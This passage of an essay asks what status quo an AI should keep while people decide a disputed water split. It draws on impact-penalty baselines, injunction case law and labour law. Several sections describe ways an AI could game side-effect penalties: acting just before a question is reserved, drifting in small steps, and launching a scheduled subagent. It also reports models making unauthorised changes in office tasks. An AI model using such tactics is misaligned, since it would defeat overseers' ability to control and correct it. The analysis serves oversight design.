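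The problem is more alarming when an AI drives a car. To reach its destination, the AI has to accelerate, after which the car keeps rolling at a constant speed unless the AI intervenes. Ahead, the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing. The AI is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. From then on, doing nothing would lead to hitting the pedestrian, so the AI receives no further penalty for it. If the penalty covers any difference from the baseline, the AI would be penalized for braking.

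Penalizing the agent in advance works only if it can avoid the first action. If the task requires that action, the agent gets the penalty whatever it does next, so it has no reason to clean up.

Better forecasting won't remove this tradeoff. The agent is undoing its own work both when it puts the vase back on the belt, which is bad, and when it closes the door, which is good. The stepwise baseline discourages the bad kind of undoing only by removing the agent's reason to do either. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended returning to a baseline that runs from the beginning and using the task reward to protect the effects that people want. Lindner and colleagues reviewed the argument a year later, concluded that offsetting was still unsolved, and called for a new baseline.

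### Ways out that need a task reward

Besides rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done, a designer could protect wanted effects by restarting the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent earns a reward. In the Vase test, the baseline would restart just after the rescue, when the vase is already safe, so the agent would have nothing to offset. Until the next reward, comparison with the baseline would still count delayed harm, such as harm from the open door.

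Neither fits an AI that is waiting for a decision. To keep rewarding the AI while its task stays done, someone has to define "done", and for the split between A and B, the assembly is still deciding that. If the reward is for total harvest, the AI earns 3 points a week more for staying at 7 and 3, so its designers are rewarding it for defending A's position. If the reward is for equal shares, they are rewarding it for defending B's. They should remove the reward once the question belongs to the assembly, but then nothing offsets the inaction baseline's pull towards 5 and 5.

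Restarting the baseline at each reward gives stranger results, because the timing of the AI's rewards would determine how much water B gets, and nobody would have chosen that timing for this purpose. The method assumes that rewards are rare and that each one marks a finished piece of work. During the wait, the AI gets no reward for the split, so its baseline stays where the last reward set it. If that reward came in week 3, the baseline is 5 and 5. If it came in week 6, the baseline is 6 and 4, and if it came just after the second shift in week 8, 7 and 3. If the AI gets a reward every week for delivering water, the baseline restarts every week and is nearly the same as the stepwise one.

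### The latest change becomes the status quo

The open door example is more relevant to a pending decision than the dropped vase example, because a contested change is an effect already under way. With the stepwise baseline, that change becomes the status quo one step after the AI makes it.

When B objects in week 9, the baseline is already 7 and 3, so the AI is penalized for going back. An AI with no task reward for the split will therefore stay at 7 and 3 until the vote. Rollouts don't change this, since they only add to the penalty the AI received in week 8. B would have had to object before the gates moved for its objection to count.

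This approach has some merit. Many people would take "keep the status quo" to mean leaving things as they are when the instruction arrives. The AI doesn't have to judge who was right about the past, and it doesn't disrupt A a second time. If the two districts agree on a temporary split in week 13 and their own engineers reset the gates, the AI has no reason to set them back.

But this baseline favors whoever acted last before the wait, and at the reservoir that was the AI. An AI that expected a question to go to the assembly could make its preferred change the week before, incur the usual penalty, and keep the result until the assembly decided. This is an inference from how the baseline works. The baseline was designed with vases and off switches in mind, where nobody was disputing the agent's last move.

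The stepwise penalty also becomes less effective as the wait gets longer. In the earlier toy calculation, the AI earned 3 points a week from moving two units to A, or 1.5 points per unit. The inaction baseline penalizes it for each moved unit every week, so any weight above 1.5 is enough to stop it. The stepwise baseline penalizes it only once per unit, while the reward keeps accumulating. A unit moved in week 9 earns 16.5 points by week 20, so the weight has to exceed 16.5. If the assembly took a year, the weight would have to exceed 78. A penalty tuned for short tasks would therefore be far too small for a slow legislature. The calculation assumes that the AI still earns something from the split, which is a good reason to remove that reward as soon as someone reserves the question.

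### Drift by small steps

Suppose that instead of tuning a weight, the designer lets the split differ each week by at most 0.15 units from what it would be if the AI did nothing. From week 9, the AI moves 0.1 units a week from B to A. Every move is within the limit because each week's baseline includes all the previous moves. After eleven moves, the gates give A 8.1 units a week and B 1.9. B has lost over a third of the 3 units it was complaining about, and over the eleven weeks it has received 6.6 units less than if the gates had not moved.

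Subtracting a penalty from the reward avoids this particular problem. Eleven changes of 0.1 units incur the same total penalty as one change of 1.1 units, so the AI can drift only if changes below some threshold carry no penalty or if the gain exceeds the penalty.

But the deviation measure can still bring back a lower penalty for gradual change. Designers often square distances so that large deviations count for more. A single move of 1.1 units then gets a penalty of 1.21, while eleven moves of 0.1 get a total of only 0.11, one eleventh as much. If the measure rounds small differences down to zero, the gradual route gets no penalty.

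The gates can end up in the same place even if the AI isn't trying to give A more water. This happens if it corrects them each week for leaks and evaporation, and its corrections err slightly in A's favour. Comparing each week with the previous one would reveal a single large error, but not a series of small ones.

The obvious remedy is to limit the total change since some fixed date, for example to 0.15 units since week 9. This works, but it replaces the stepwise baseline with a fixed one for limiting total change. Someone has to choose the date, and B will ask why it should be week 9 rather than week 7.

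### Handing the work to another agent

Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection in the forum post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. Suppose the agent builds a second agent, a *subagent*, that pursues the same goal, and then does nothing from then on. The first agent's actual state always matches its baseline state, at least where chance plays no part, so its penalty is zero. The subagent can do anything, provided it never forces the first agent to act.

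The inaction baseline does not collapse in this way, because it doesn't depend on anything the agent has done. But a subagent may still offer a way around the penalty if the penalty measures what the original agent is able to do. A penalty that measures facts about the world, such as the water level, is the same whichever agent changed them.

Victoria Krakovna replied in the comments that this was another case of delayed effects, and that nobody should use the stepwise baseline without rollouts anyway. With rollouts, the designer would compare a forecast in which the agent builds the subagent and then does nothing with one in which it does nothing from the start. The first forecast would include whatever the subagent went on to do. In Armstrong's example, the agent escaped the penalty only because the penalty tracked whether the agent itself could press a certain red button, which the subagent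 never went near. Krakovna suggested choosing the tracked goals so that any subagent would achieve at least one of them, and the agent would then be penalized for creating it.

Armstrong accepted that rollouts help but thought they left two gaps. First, they in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent creates the subagent, so the agent has some control over where its baseline begins. Second, the penalty for creating a subagent has to be larger than the penalty for the alternatives, but a capable subagent could control its effects so finely that creating it would be penalized less than almost any other useful action. Krakovna agreed that the relative size of the penalties mattered, and added that an agent might also gain from switching baselines because rollouts can repeatedly penalize routine corrections, such as steering along a winding road.

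Krakovna's reply answers the claim that a subagent makes the penalty vanish, but not Armstrong's point about the starting moment, which matters more for a pending decision. At the reservoir, the subagent could be as simple as a scheduled program. Suppose that in week 8, before anyone has reserved the question, the AI writes one that will move 0.1 units a week from B to A, starting in week 9. With rollouts, the AI is penalised for the whole shift in week 8. Afterwards it does nothing, the gates gradually move towards 8.1 and 1.9, and every weekly comparison gives a distance of zero. If the clerk asks the AI in week 12 to keep the status quo, cancelling the program would count as a change.

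### Who uses this baseline now

Researchers still use the stepwise baseline in small simulated worlds. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) adopted it in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, partly because it doesn't penalize inaction. Their environments are based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent has to reach a goal and should avoid breaking vats unnecessarily, but it should break one if someone is trapped inside.

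In one layout that Tong and colleagues tested, a vat with a person inside stood on the shortest route to the goal. An agent rewarded only for the task rescued the person 98.7% of the time, because smashing the vat was the quickest way through. Adding the side-effect penalty cut the rescue rate to 0.3%, because the agent was penalized for breaking the vat but not for leaving the person in it. A separate reward for the person's interests raised the rate to 99.8%.

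The failing intake is a similar case. From week 10 the AI incurs no penalty for letting the water fall, so if the assembly wants the AI to keep the water running during the wait, it has to assign that duty separately.

Few studies have tested the idea on language models, which now power most AI agents. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) compare each action a model proposes with a fallback such as doing nothing. But their guarantee assumes that the fallback is harmless, and they concede that a harmless fallback can be hard to find.

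Other researchers have replaced the comparison with a list of permissions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised. A program then replayed the model's changes and flagged any that were not on the list, apart from some routine bookkeeping. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest, at 38.8%, when the request was ambiguous and the models should have asked before changing anything, as they had been explicitly instructed to do. Newer models may do better, but the clerk's message in week 12 is an ambiguous request of this kind.

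A list like this would stop the drift at the reservoir, because if moving 0.1 units from B to A isn't on the list, the eleventh move is as unauthorised as the first. It would also apply to a schedule that the AI wrote after the list came into force. But it governs only what the AI does from then on. The shift in week 8 came before anyone thought a list was necessary, and whoever writes one in week 12 still has to decide whether it starts from 7 and 3.

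## Which was the last state that nobody contested?

Judges often face the same problem as the assembly's clerk. One side changes something, the other objects, and the case will take months or years, so the judge has to say how everyone should behave in the meantime. American judges do this with a *preliminary injunction*, an order that tells a party what it must or must not do before the court decides who is right. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026), written for the US Congress, such orders are meant to preserve the status quo while the case goes on, as are some *stays*, orders that pause a government action or a lower court's ruling.

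Lannetti (2015) explains in *The "Test"--Or Lack Thereof--For Issuance of Virginia Temporary Injunctions* that a judge who acts this early can go wrong in two ways. If the judge refuses the order and the applicant later wins, the applicant may have suffered irreparable harm. If the judge grants it and the applicant later loses, the other side has had to obey, under threat of prison, for no good reason. Judges therefore weigh how likely the applicant is to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without the order, how much the order would harm the other side, and what the public interest requires. Some courts also demand a stronger case from anyone who wants to change the status quo, so their choice of status quo strongly influences who gets their way during the wait.

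### Two companies called Avis

The usual American definition of the status quo comes from a dispute between Avis and Tanner Motor Livery. Tanner had rented out cars in southern California under the Avis name since 1947, and had held exclusive licences there since 1956. In May 1962 Avis wrote that it was ending the licences because Tanner had not paid its fees. Tanner denied being in default and carried on. On August 16 a subsidiary of Avis began renting out cars under the same name in parts of Tanner's territory, and in October Avis sued. One trial judge ordered Avis to stop competing with Tanner until the court had decided the case. Two weeks later a second judge cancelled that order and granted Avis the opposite one.

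In *Tanner Motor Livery v. Avis* (1963), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the second judge. Quoting a 1958 case, it defined the status quo as "the last uncontested status which preceded the pending controversy". Tanner had been an Avis licensee for many years, and Avis was trying to change the arrangement, which had made money for both companies.

If the court had preserved the situation on the day Avis sued, it would have kept two rival Avis businesses in the market, including one that Avis had set up seven weeks earlier. The Ninth Circuit returned to this point in *GoTo.com v. Walt Disney* (2000). If the status quo were the situation just before a lawsuit, nobody could get an order against unlawful conduct that had already begun.

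The *Tanner* formula's main attraction for a waiting AI is that, unlike under the stepwise baseline, a change that someone promptly disputes never becomes the status quo. An AI that expects to lose a question to the assembly therefore gains nothing by moving the gates the week before. B put up with 6 and 4 from week 4 to week 8, then objected to 7 and 3 within a week, so the AI should put the gates back to 6 and 4 until the vote. It can work this out from a record of where the gates stood and who complained, without forecasting anything or imagining a world without the AI.

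The reservoir case differs from *Tanner* in who bears the burden of going back to the old arrangement. In *Tanner* it fell on Avis, which had disturbed the arrangement. At the reservoir the AI disturbed it, but A loses the water. The formula still stops the AI from profiting by its own move, assuming it had anything to gain, but A may fairly say that it did nothing wrong and is bearing the loss from someone else's mistake.

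The Ninth Circuit also warned that its principles were not "hard and fast rules", because situations vary too much. The first trial judge had used some of that freedom. Tanner had to comply with its contracts while the order lasted, and the judge found that both sides should keep accounts of their business, which would help a court work out later what either side owed. An AI's record of B's shortfall would serve the same purpose. But a judge was expected to know when to depart from the formula, and an AI that has only the formula in its instructions lacks that judgment.

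### Four status quos for one law

The formula works less well for a new law that somebody challenges at once than for two companies that have dealt with each other for fifteen years. In 2023 Idaho banned certain medical treatments for transgender minors, starting January 1, 2024. Two children and their parents sued, and a few days before the ban was due to start, a trial judge blocked the whole law for everyone in the state. The Ninth Circuit left that order in place. In *Labrador v. Poe* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed Idaho to enforce the law while the lawsuit continued, except against the treatments the two children were seeking.

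Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, wrote separately about how the Court should handle such requests. One suggestion was that it should simply preserve the status quo. Kavanaugh replied that for a new law this could mean at least four things:

- the situation before the legislature passed the law;
- the situation after it passed the law but before any judge blocked it;
- the situation after the trial court ruled on an injunction;
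- the situation after the appeals court ruled.

Kavanaugh thought that each was defensible and that there was "no good blanket answer". (In Idaho's case, three of the four come to the same thing in practice, since the law was not in force before enactment, after the trial judge's order or after the appeal. Like the starting-state and inaction baselines before the drought, they would have been easy to mistake for one another.)

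Kavanaugh argued that settling on one definition would not help, because any fixed rule would give bad results in some cases. If the status quo is always the situation before the law, anyone who sues can block a plainly constitutional law until the case is decided, which he said usually takes one to three years or more. If it is always the situation after the law, a government can enforce a plainly unconstitutional one for just as long.

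Barrett had raised the same difficulty a month earlier in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Texas* (2024). Texas had passed a law that let it arrest and remove some noncitizens, a trial judge had blocked the law, and an appeals court had temporarily lifted the block. In a footnote, Barrett wrote that there is "no settled way of defining 'the status quo.'" She cited some appeals court decisions that define it as the situation before the challenged law or rule, and others that define it as the situation before a court stepped in. The Ninth Circuit, where the *Tanner* formula comes from, has decisions in both groups. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, had no doubt that the status quo was the division of power between Texas and the federal government that had lasted for over a century, and that the appeals court had upset it by letting the new law take effect.

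These opinions haven't displaced the older formula. The Ninth Circuit repeated it in January 2025, in *Keene v. San Francisco*, and a trial court in California was still quoting it in August 2026. But Kavanaugh and Barrett show that the phrase "last uncontested" identifies the status quo less clearly than it seems to, because when two sides disagree about which change started the controversy, they will also disagree about what came just before it.

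### Guessing how the decision will go

Some lawyers would have courts stop considering the status quo altogether when deciding on preliminary injunctions. Thomas Lee made an influential attack on it in *Preliminary Injunctions and the Status Quo* (2001). *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray, 2026) cites that paper as a critique of the doctrine that these orders are supposed to preserve the status quo. Lannetti, a judge in Virginia, draws on Lee to observe that courts use the idea in two quite different ways. Some use it only to describe the general purpose of preliminary orders, while others use it to raise the burden on an applicant who wants something changed. Lannetti recommends that Virginia's courts adopt a test that leaves out the status quo. The applicant would have to show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that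 it would be harmed more without the order than the other side would be with it. The public interest could still outweigh these factors.

Kavanaugh's alternative is similar. When both sides face serious harm, he thinks it is fairest to let the side that will probably win in the end have its way in the meantime.

A waiting AI should not forecast the decision as a judge does in a preliminary hearing. To do so at the reservoir, it would have to predict the assembly's vote and set the gates to match. If it thought A had the votes, it would leave the gates at 7 and 3, and if it thought B had them, it would move the gates towards B's request. The judge is at least forecasting a decision that a court will make by applying law to evidence. The AI would be acting on a guess about what people will want after a debate they haven't had yet, and members who saw the gates already set to the predicted result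 might reasonably wonder why they were debating.

The approach has critics even when courts use it. In *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction*, Bray (2025) complains that who is likely to win is becoming the only factor that counts, so an order meant to hold things in place now speeds up the final decision. Bray wants judges to go back to protecting their ability to give a proper remedy later. Lee's and Kavanaugh's criticisms of the status quo are strong, but courts can give it up because they have something to replace it with. An AI that has lost its authority over the split does not have that option, at least not in this form.

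### Who made the change

Perhaps the right starting point depends on who made the disputed change. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about how widely trial judges can block federal policies, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the Supreme Court should settle whether the government can enforce major new statutes and executive actions while the courts decide if they are lawful. CBS News reported that no other justice joined his opinion.

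In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Kavanaugh's CASA Concurrence Moves Away From Abstractions About The Shadow Docket*, law professor Josh Blackman objects that Kavanaugh lumped statutes together with presidential actions. Blackman argues that a statute has the backing of elected legislators and should normally take effect while people challenge it. A president often acts alone because the legislature would not support the change, so Blackman thinks judges should presume in favour of the situation before the president acted.

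The Supreme Court does not follow this as a rule. In March 2026 President Trump ordered the Postal Service to deliver mail-in ballots only to voters on a list kept by the federal government, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump voting executive order to move forward pending challenges* (2026). A judge in Massachusetts blocked the order, but in August the Supreme Court lifted the block while the government appealed, over two dissents. JURIST's *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order* (2026) reports that the majority expressly left open whether the order was lawful. Blackman's presumption would have favored keeping the block, though other considerations can override a presumption.

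The distinction is still useful for an AI. Nobody voted for the AI's two shifts at the reservoir, so there is even less reason to keep them in force than there is for an executive order. If the assembly had voted for 7 and 3 in week 8 and B had then challenged the vote, Blackman's reasoning implies that the AI should carry out the vote until someone overturned it. That seems right, since it would be odd for an AI to suspend an assembly's decision because the losing district complained. So the AI should treat its own unapproved changes as the easiest to reverse, and changes made by people with authority over the question as the hardest. This is an inference from an argument about presidents and legislatures, but the underlying reason, that some changes have more consent than others, applies well to an AI's changes too.

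### Who may object, and by when

In court, only the parties to a case can contest anything in it, they do so in writing, and a judge hears both sides before deciding which arrangement was the last peaceful one. The formula itself doesn't specify who can contest an arrangement, how they must do it, or who decides which arrangement was the last peaceful one. Someone has to settle these questions before an AI can apply the formula.

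The answer depends on who may object. If any farmer in either district can, the reservoir has probably never gone a week without an objection. If only the districts' councils can, an arrangement may go uncontested simply because a council has not met. Whoever installs the AI could avoid most of these problems by listing in advance the people or bodies whose objections count.

Even with the list, people could argue over what counts as an objection. In *Tanner*, the controversy might have begun with Avis's letter in May, the arrival of its subsidiary in August or the lawsuit in October. The Ninth Circuit didn't have to choose a date because the arrangement before the letter was so old and clear. The reservoir has no such long undisputed period. Suppose an engineer from B grumbled to a colleague at the waterworks in week 5. If that counts as an objection, the dispute began before the second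 shift, and the last uncontested split is 5 and 5. A workable rule would require the objector to send a dated message to a known address, naming the disputed arrangement.

The answer also depends on how long silence must last before it counts as acceptance. B objected five weeks after the first shift. If the districts have four weeks to object to a change, B's objection comes too late for that shift and the AI goes back to 6 and 4. If they have six, B can still contest both shifts and the AI goes back to 5 and 5. The word "uncontested" doesn't specify the period, yet the choice changes B's share by a unit of water a week. The period should probably be longer than the gap between council meetings, and both districts should know it beforehand.

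The formula still handles slow drift much less well than a single large change. Suppose the AI had cut B's weekly share by another 0.1 units each week, starting in week 1, and given the difference to A. By week 20, when B first complained, B would be getting 2 units a week less. With six weeks to object, B could undo roughly the last six cuts and recover 0.6 units a week. The rest would have become the status quo because B had not objected in time.

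### When B did not know

That result seems unfair if B could not have noticed what was happening. The Tenth Circuit's *O Centro Espirita Beneficiente Uniao do Vegetal v. Ashcroft* (2004) is a case of this kind. A small religious group in the United States had been importing hoasca, a ceremonial tea that contains the banned drug DMT, and describing it on import forms as herbal tea. When officials found out, they seized the tea, and the group sued. On one view, the status quo was the group's established practice of drinking the tea, which the government had interrupted. On another, it was the government's enforcement of the drug laws, which the group had been evading.

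Judge Michael Murphy, writing on this point for seven of the thirteen judges, chose enforcement as the status quo. He reasoned that nobody can contest what a party hides, so a court should date the status quo from when everyone "knew or should have known" the important facts. Murphy also held that the status quo depends on how people actually stood towards each other, whatever their legal rights turn out to be. Otherwise a judge would count the strength of each side's case twice, once in choosing the status quo and again in deciding who was likely to win. This second holding suits an AI well, because it lets the AI apply the formula without judging which district deserves more water.

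Murphy's approach changes the answer in the reservoir case if B never heard about the shift in week 4. B then had no chance to object to the 6 and 4 split, and the last split it knowingly accepted was 5 and 5. Even seeing its canal fall from 5 units to 4 may not have been enough, because B could have blamed a leak without realizing that the split had changed. Murphy was writing about deliberate concealment, and the AI may only have failed to mention the change. But extending the approach to this case seems justified, because people who don't know about a change haven't accepted it, whatever the reason they don't know.

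B should have known about a change if the AI published its gate settings every week on a page that B's engineers normally read, but not if the AI buried them in a log of ten thousand lines. The simplest protection is for the AI to notify both districts of every change in plain words, and to start the period for objections only when they confirm receipt. This would also make slow drift visible, since B would get a notice of each 0.1-unit change and could add them up.

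Six of the thirteen judges thought that Murphy's side gave the status quo too much weight. Judge Stephanie Seymour argued that preserving it is only a means of preventing irreparable harm, and that a court should change a status quo that is causing the harm. Murphy answered that any harm that occurs when a court leaves things alone comes from the parties or from outside, whereas a court that changes things causes the harm itself and is responsible for it. Even so, eight judges voted to let the group keep drinking its tea until the trial.

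Murphy's answer is weaker for the AI than for a judge. A judge comes to a dispute from outside, but the AI moved the gates to 7 and 3, so it is responsible for B's loss even if it now leaves them alone. If it went back to 6 and 4, it would be responsible for A losing a unit each week. Because the AI causes a loss either way, one of the usual reasons for preferring the present arrangement doesn't apply. Seymour's argument, however, applies fully to the failing intake, where an AI that kept to the last uncontested release would leave both districts without water.

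### No calm before the dispute

Sometimes nobody can find an uncontested state. Suppose B had been protesting against the equal split since the dam opened, and still was on the day the AI took over. The AI could search further back, to the first agreement about the dam or to the river before there was one, but the further it goes, the less the result has to do with how anyone lives now. At that point the formula no longer gives a useful answer, and the AI should tell the clerk so.

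The assembly could let a small committee set a temporary split within a few days, much as a court can issue an *administrative stay*, a very short order that gives judges time to read the papers before deciding whether to grant a stay. Barrett cautions in *United States v. Texas* that even these orders are not neutral, because the judge has made a quick judgment about which mistake would do less harm. They also tend to last longer than their purpose requires. Sotomayor's dissent lists five administrative stays from a single appeals court that lasted between 41 and 85 days. In the reservoir case, the whole wait from B's objection to the vote is 77 days, so a temporary split without an end date could easily become the decision.

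The opposite worry is that districts will object in bad faith and create too many disputes. If every objection restores the earlier arrangement, a district can object to any change it dislikes and keep the old terms until the assembly votes. Going from 3 units back to 4 would gain B 11 units between week 9 and week 20, and B loses nothing by objecting. The longer the assembly takes, the more a district gains from an objection. Courts can dismiss a hopeless claim early, but an AI that did this would be judging the question it is supposed to leave to the assembly.

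A second legal device relies less on the AI's judgment. Courts require an applicant for a preliminary injunction to post a bond, which compensates the other side if the order turns out to be mistaken. B could likewise promise to pay A for the 11 units if the assembly decides that 7 and 3 was right. An honest objector who expects to win would accept that more readily than one who is stalling. But if B were too poor to pay, the district with the least water might be unable to afford to object, and the assembly would have to cap the sum or waive it.

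Even if the objection is honest, the notice was proper and the date is agreed, the AI must still choose how to divide the water during the drought. The districts received 6 and 4 units in weeks when 10 flowed in. Now that only 6 flow in, the AI could keep the proportions, giving them 3.6 and 2.4, or cut both by the same amount, giving them 4 and 2. Nobody contested the original split while it lasted, but the districts never had to say whether they were agreeing to the amounts or to the proportions.

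## When the world keeps changing, is the status quo a state or a practice?

In ordinary weeks, the amounts, the proportions and the water level all stayed the same. Once the inflow drops to 6, the AI can't preserve all three.

Suppose the AI moved the gates back to 6 and 4 when B objected in week 9, so the reservoir is full when the drought begins a week later. The AI could then hold a level steady, follow a rule or continue a trend.

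| What stays the same | Weekly release to A and B | Storage at week 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The level of deliveries | 6 and 4 | 60, after the intake fails in week 17.5 |
| The level of storage | 6 in total, split not specified | 100 |
| A rule: release what flows in, 60% of it to A | 3.6 and 2.4 | 100 |
| A trend: one more unit moves from B to A every four weeks | 8 and 2 from week 12, 9 and 1 from week 16, 10 and 0 from week 20 | 60, after the intake fails in week 17.5 |

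Following the trend, which extends the AI's own shifts in weeks 4 and 8, would close B's gate on the day of the vote. The rule does much better because it keeps the intake working. It also determines the split, which a storage target does not.

But it isn't clear that this was ever the rule, since "release 10 units" and "give A two units more than B" would have led to the same gate settings in ordinary weeks. Only records from a time when the inflow changed, such as an earlier drought, could show which rule the waterworks' human operators had been following. They would also show whether an AI that keeps storage at 100 is interfering with a natural change or carrying on as the operators had.

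### Today's conditions or a forecast

Some trends, such as the drought or a town's growth, have nothing to do with the AI. California's courts have had to decide whether to count such trends, because the state requires public agencies to report a project's environmental effects before approving it.

In *Neighbors for Smart Rail v. Exposition Metro Line Construction Authority* (2013), a residents' group challenged the report on a light-rail line to Santa Monica. The report had measured the line's effects on traffic and air quality only against conditions forecast for 2030. The California Supreme Court held that agencies should normally compare a project with existing conditions, and may omit that comparison only if it would be misleading or uninformative. The rail authority had not shown this, but the court let the project go ahead because the mistake had not deprived the public of important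 information.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a proposal counts as a loss or a gain. Suppose that in week 12, when the reservoir holds 92 units, someone proposes a cut in releases that would leave 65 units at week 20. That is 27 units less than the reservoir holds now, but 5 more than the 60 forecast for week 20 without the cut. The assembly should see both figures, and the court left agencies free to publish them.

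That settles how to measure a proposal, but the AI also has to set the gates every week. American labour law is more useful here, because employers must keep paying and scheduling their workers while they bargain with a union.

### Raises that fall due during bargaining

An employer whose workers have chosen a union must bargain with it over pay, hours and working conditions, and generally may not change them on its own in the meantime. But regular changes can be part of a job. If everyone has had a raise each January for ten years, an employer that skips it because talks are under way has changed the terms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Demise of the Past-Practice Defense* (2023) explains that keeping the status quo therefore sometimes requires an employer to keep making changes. Lawyers call a status quo that consists of an established practice the *dynamic status quo*.

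The leading case is *NLRB v. Katz* (1962). The NLRB is the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that decides such disputes. A steel products company gave some workers merit raises while bargaining with a new union, and argued that it was only continuing its usual quarterly or semiannual reviews. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the raises were "informed by a large measure of discretion", unlike automatic raises to which an employer has already committed itself. When a company decides each time who deserves a raise, the union can't tell whether the company is following its practice or departing from it.

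Disputes over health insurance are the most like the reservoir. The NLRB's *Wendt Corporation* (2023), which reviews six decades of these cases, describes an employer that had always split premiums with its workers in fixed ratios of 80 to 20 and 60 to 40. When premiums rose during bargaining, the employer could split the increase in the same ratios. At another employer, a policy manual capped the company's contribution at a dollar amount. The cap was the status quo there, so the company could leave its workers to pay the increase.

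Premiums rose in both cases, and what counted as "no change" depended on whether the old arrangement had set a ratio or an amount. The same is true for the districts, which have only 6 units of water to share in the drought. If they were entitled to a 60:40 split, A gets 3.6 units and B gets 2.4. If A was entitled to 6 units and B to whatever was left, A gets all 6 and B gets nothing. If B was entitled to 4 units and A to whatever was left, B gets 4 and A gets 2.

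### How much discretion is too much?

The NLRB has repeatedly changed its answer to this question. In 2016 it held that employers could not keep making discretionary changes under an expired contract clause. A year later, in *Raytheon Network Centric Systems*, it overruled that decision. Raytheon had changed its workers' health benefits every year for eleven years, and the Board let it continue during bargaining. It ruled that employers could make changes "similar in kind and degree" to past ones, even if they used a lot of discretion. The Board reasoned that a change in line with a regular pattern is not really a change, and that letting employers do what they had always done keeps labour relations stable.

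Wendt, a company in New York State, relied on this argument. Its workers unionized in June 2017, and in February 2018, during talks on a first contract, it temporarily laid off ten of them without bargaining over the layoffs. It pointed to layoffs in 2001, 2002, 2003, 2009 and 2015, and said it had done what it always did when work was short. The NLRB ruled against Wendt, but a federal appeals court sent the question back in 2022 because the agency had not adequately addressed that argument, according to Justia's *Wendt Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2022).

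The NLRB then looked at all five layoffs and reached the same conclusion. Wendt had laid people off in 5 years out of 17, with two gaps of five full years, so workers could not have expected layoffs as a regular part of the job. Wendt objected that frequency was the wrong test, because the company's practice was to lay people off during slowdowns, however often those came. The Board replied that if normal rises and falls in work led to layoffs, there would have been far more of them.

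Wendt's objection has some force for a reservoir. A drought rule may apply only once in twenty years, and counting the years in which it applied would show only that droughts are rare. It makes more sense to ask in what share of droughts the operators followed the rule. But this works only if the rule defines a drought. Wendt had never fixed how little work would lead to a layoff, how many people would go or for how long, so nobody could check whether it had kept to its practice. A rule that starts when inflow drops below 8 units doesn't have that problem.

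Wendt had lost even under *Raytheon*, but the Board went on to overrule *Raytheon*'s test and return to the one it drew from *Katz*. An employer may now make a change alone during bargaining only if the change continues a regular, long-standing practice and doesn't involve a large measure of discretion. The clearest case is a change that is set by an established formula whose inputs the employer can't readily influence.

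Marvin Kaplan, a Board member who agreed that the layoffs were unlawful, thought the court had given the Board no opening to reconsider *Raytheon*. He also objected that the majority was in effect disqualifying any practice that involved discretion. This is a serious worry, because few workplace changes involve no discretion. The majority denied setting such a strict standard, and its account of earlier cases supports the denial. For example, a company that gives a raise every year but decides the amount each time must keep giving the raise and bargain with the union over the amount.

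The law may soon change again. On August 26, 2026, the NLRB's general counsel, Crystal Carey, announced a plan to challenge *Wendt* and its companion case, *Tecnocap*. In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026), Carey argues that the two decisions slow down labour contracts by making the parties bargain over every issue, even where there is a long-standing practice. Regional offices are to apply existing law in the meantime. *A New NLRB Majority* (2026), by the law firm Taft, notes that Republicans gained a 3-1 majority on the Board in August, which gives them the three votes the Board traditionally requires to overrule a precedent. Taft expects the Board to reverse precedents case by case over one to two years. The first reversal, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*, concerned the discipline of workers who lose their temper.

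### Which adjustments may the AI keep making?

Some of the reasons for the labour rule don't apply to an AI waiting for a decision, since it ideally has no stake in the outcome. The NLRB in *Wendt* was also concerned that an employer's one-sided changes make a union look powerless to its own members, which is less of a risk for an assembly.

The reason given in *Katz* applies better, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If the practice was to use judgment, nobody else can check whether a new decision follows it. This is at least as true of an AI as of a manager. This suggests that a waiting AI may go on making adjustments that other people could work out for themselves, but should stop making those that depend on its own judgment. To test this, an engineer from each district could separately calculate the gate settings from the published rule and the week's readings. If they get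 the same answer as the AI, the adjustment is part of the status quo.

It also matters which quantities the rule depends on. The AI can't control rainfall, so it has little room to manipulate a rule based on inflow. But it at least partly controls storage. If the rule cuts B's share whenever the reservoir falls below 90 units, the AI could trigger the cut by releasing more water the week before. A rule based on the AI's own forecast of what the crops need would be worse, since only the AI would know how it had made the forecast.

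By this test, the AI may keep dividing the inflow 60 to 40 and using a fixed table to correct for evaporation, if that was the practice. If A's fields look dry, it still may not send A an extra unit. Some practices are only partly fixed. If the AI has raised total releases every May but chosen the amount each year, the increase in May is part of the status quo, but someone else should decide the amount.

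The comparison with labour law weakens here. An employer can ask the union about the amount and may have an answer within days, but the assembly won't decide until week 20. Somebody has to be available to answer such questions until then, or the AI needs an agreed default, such as last year's amount.

Carey's complaint about bargaining over every issue also applies. An AI that sent the clerk every small judgment would soon be ignored, and even reading the inflow takes some judgment if two gauges disagree. In cases about individual employees' schedules, the NLRB let employers keep making routine changes because stopping these adjustments could bring a business "to a grinding halt". Flushing silt from the gates on a different day because of a storm seems to be a similar adjustment. Moving even small amounts of water between the districts is not, because that is what the assembly is deciding.

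An AI could also easily replace much of its judgment with a formula by writing a short program for the gates and letting both districts test it before the wait begins. But if it writes the program in week 12, after the dispute has started, it still has to use its own judgment to choose between "60%" and "two units more". Someone with authority over the water would have to approve the formula, or the AI would have to take it from records older than the dispute.

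### When the AI set the pattern itself

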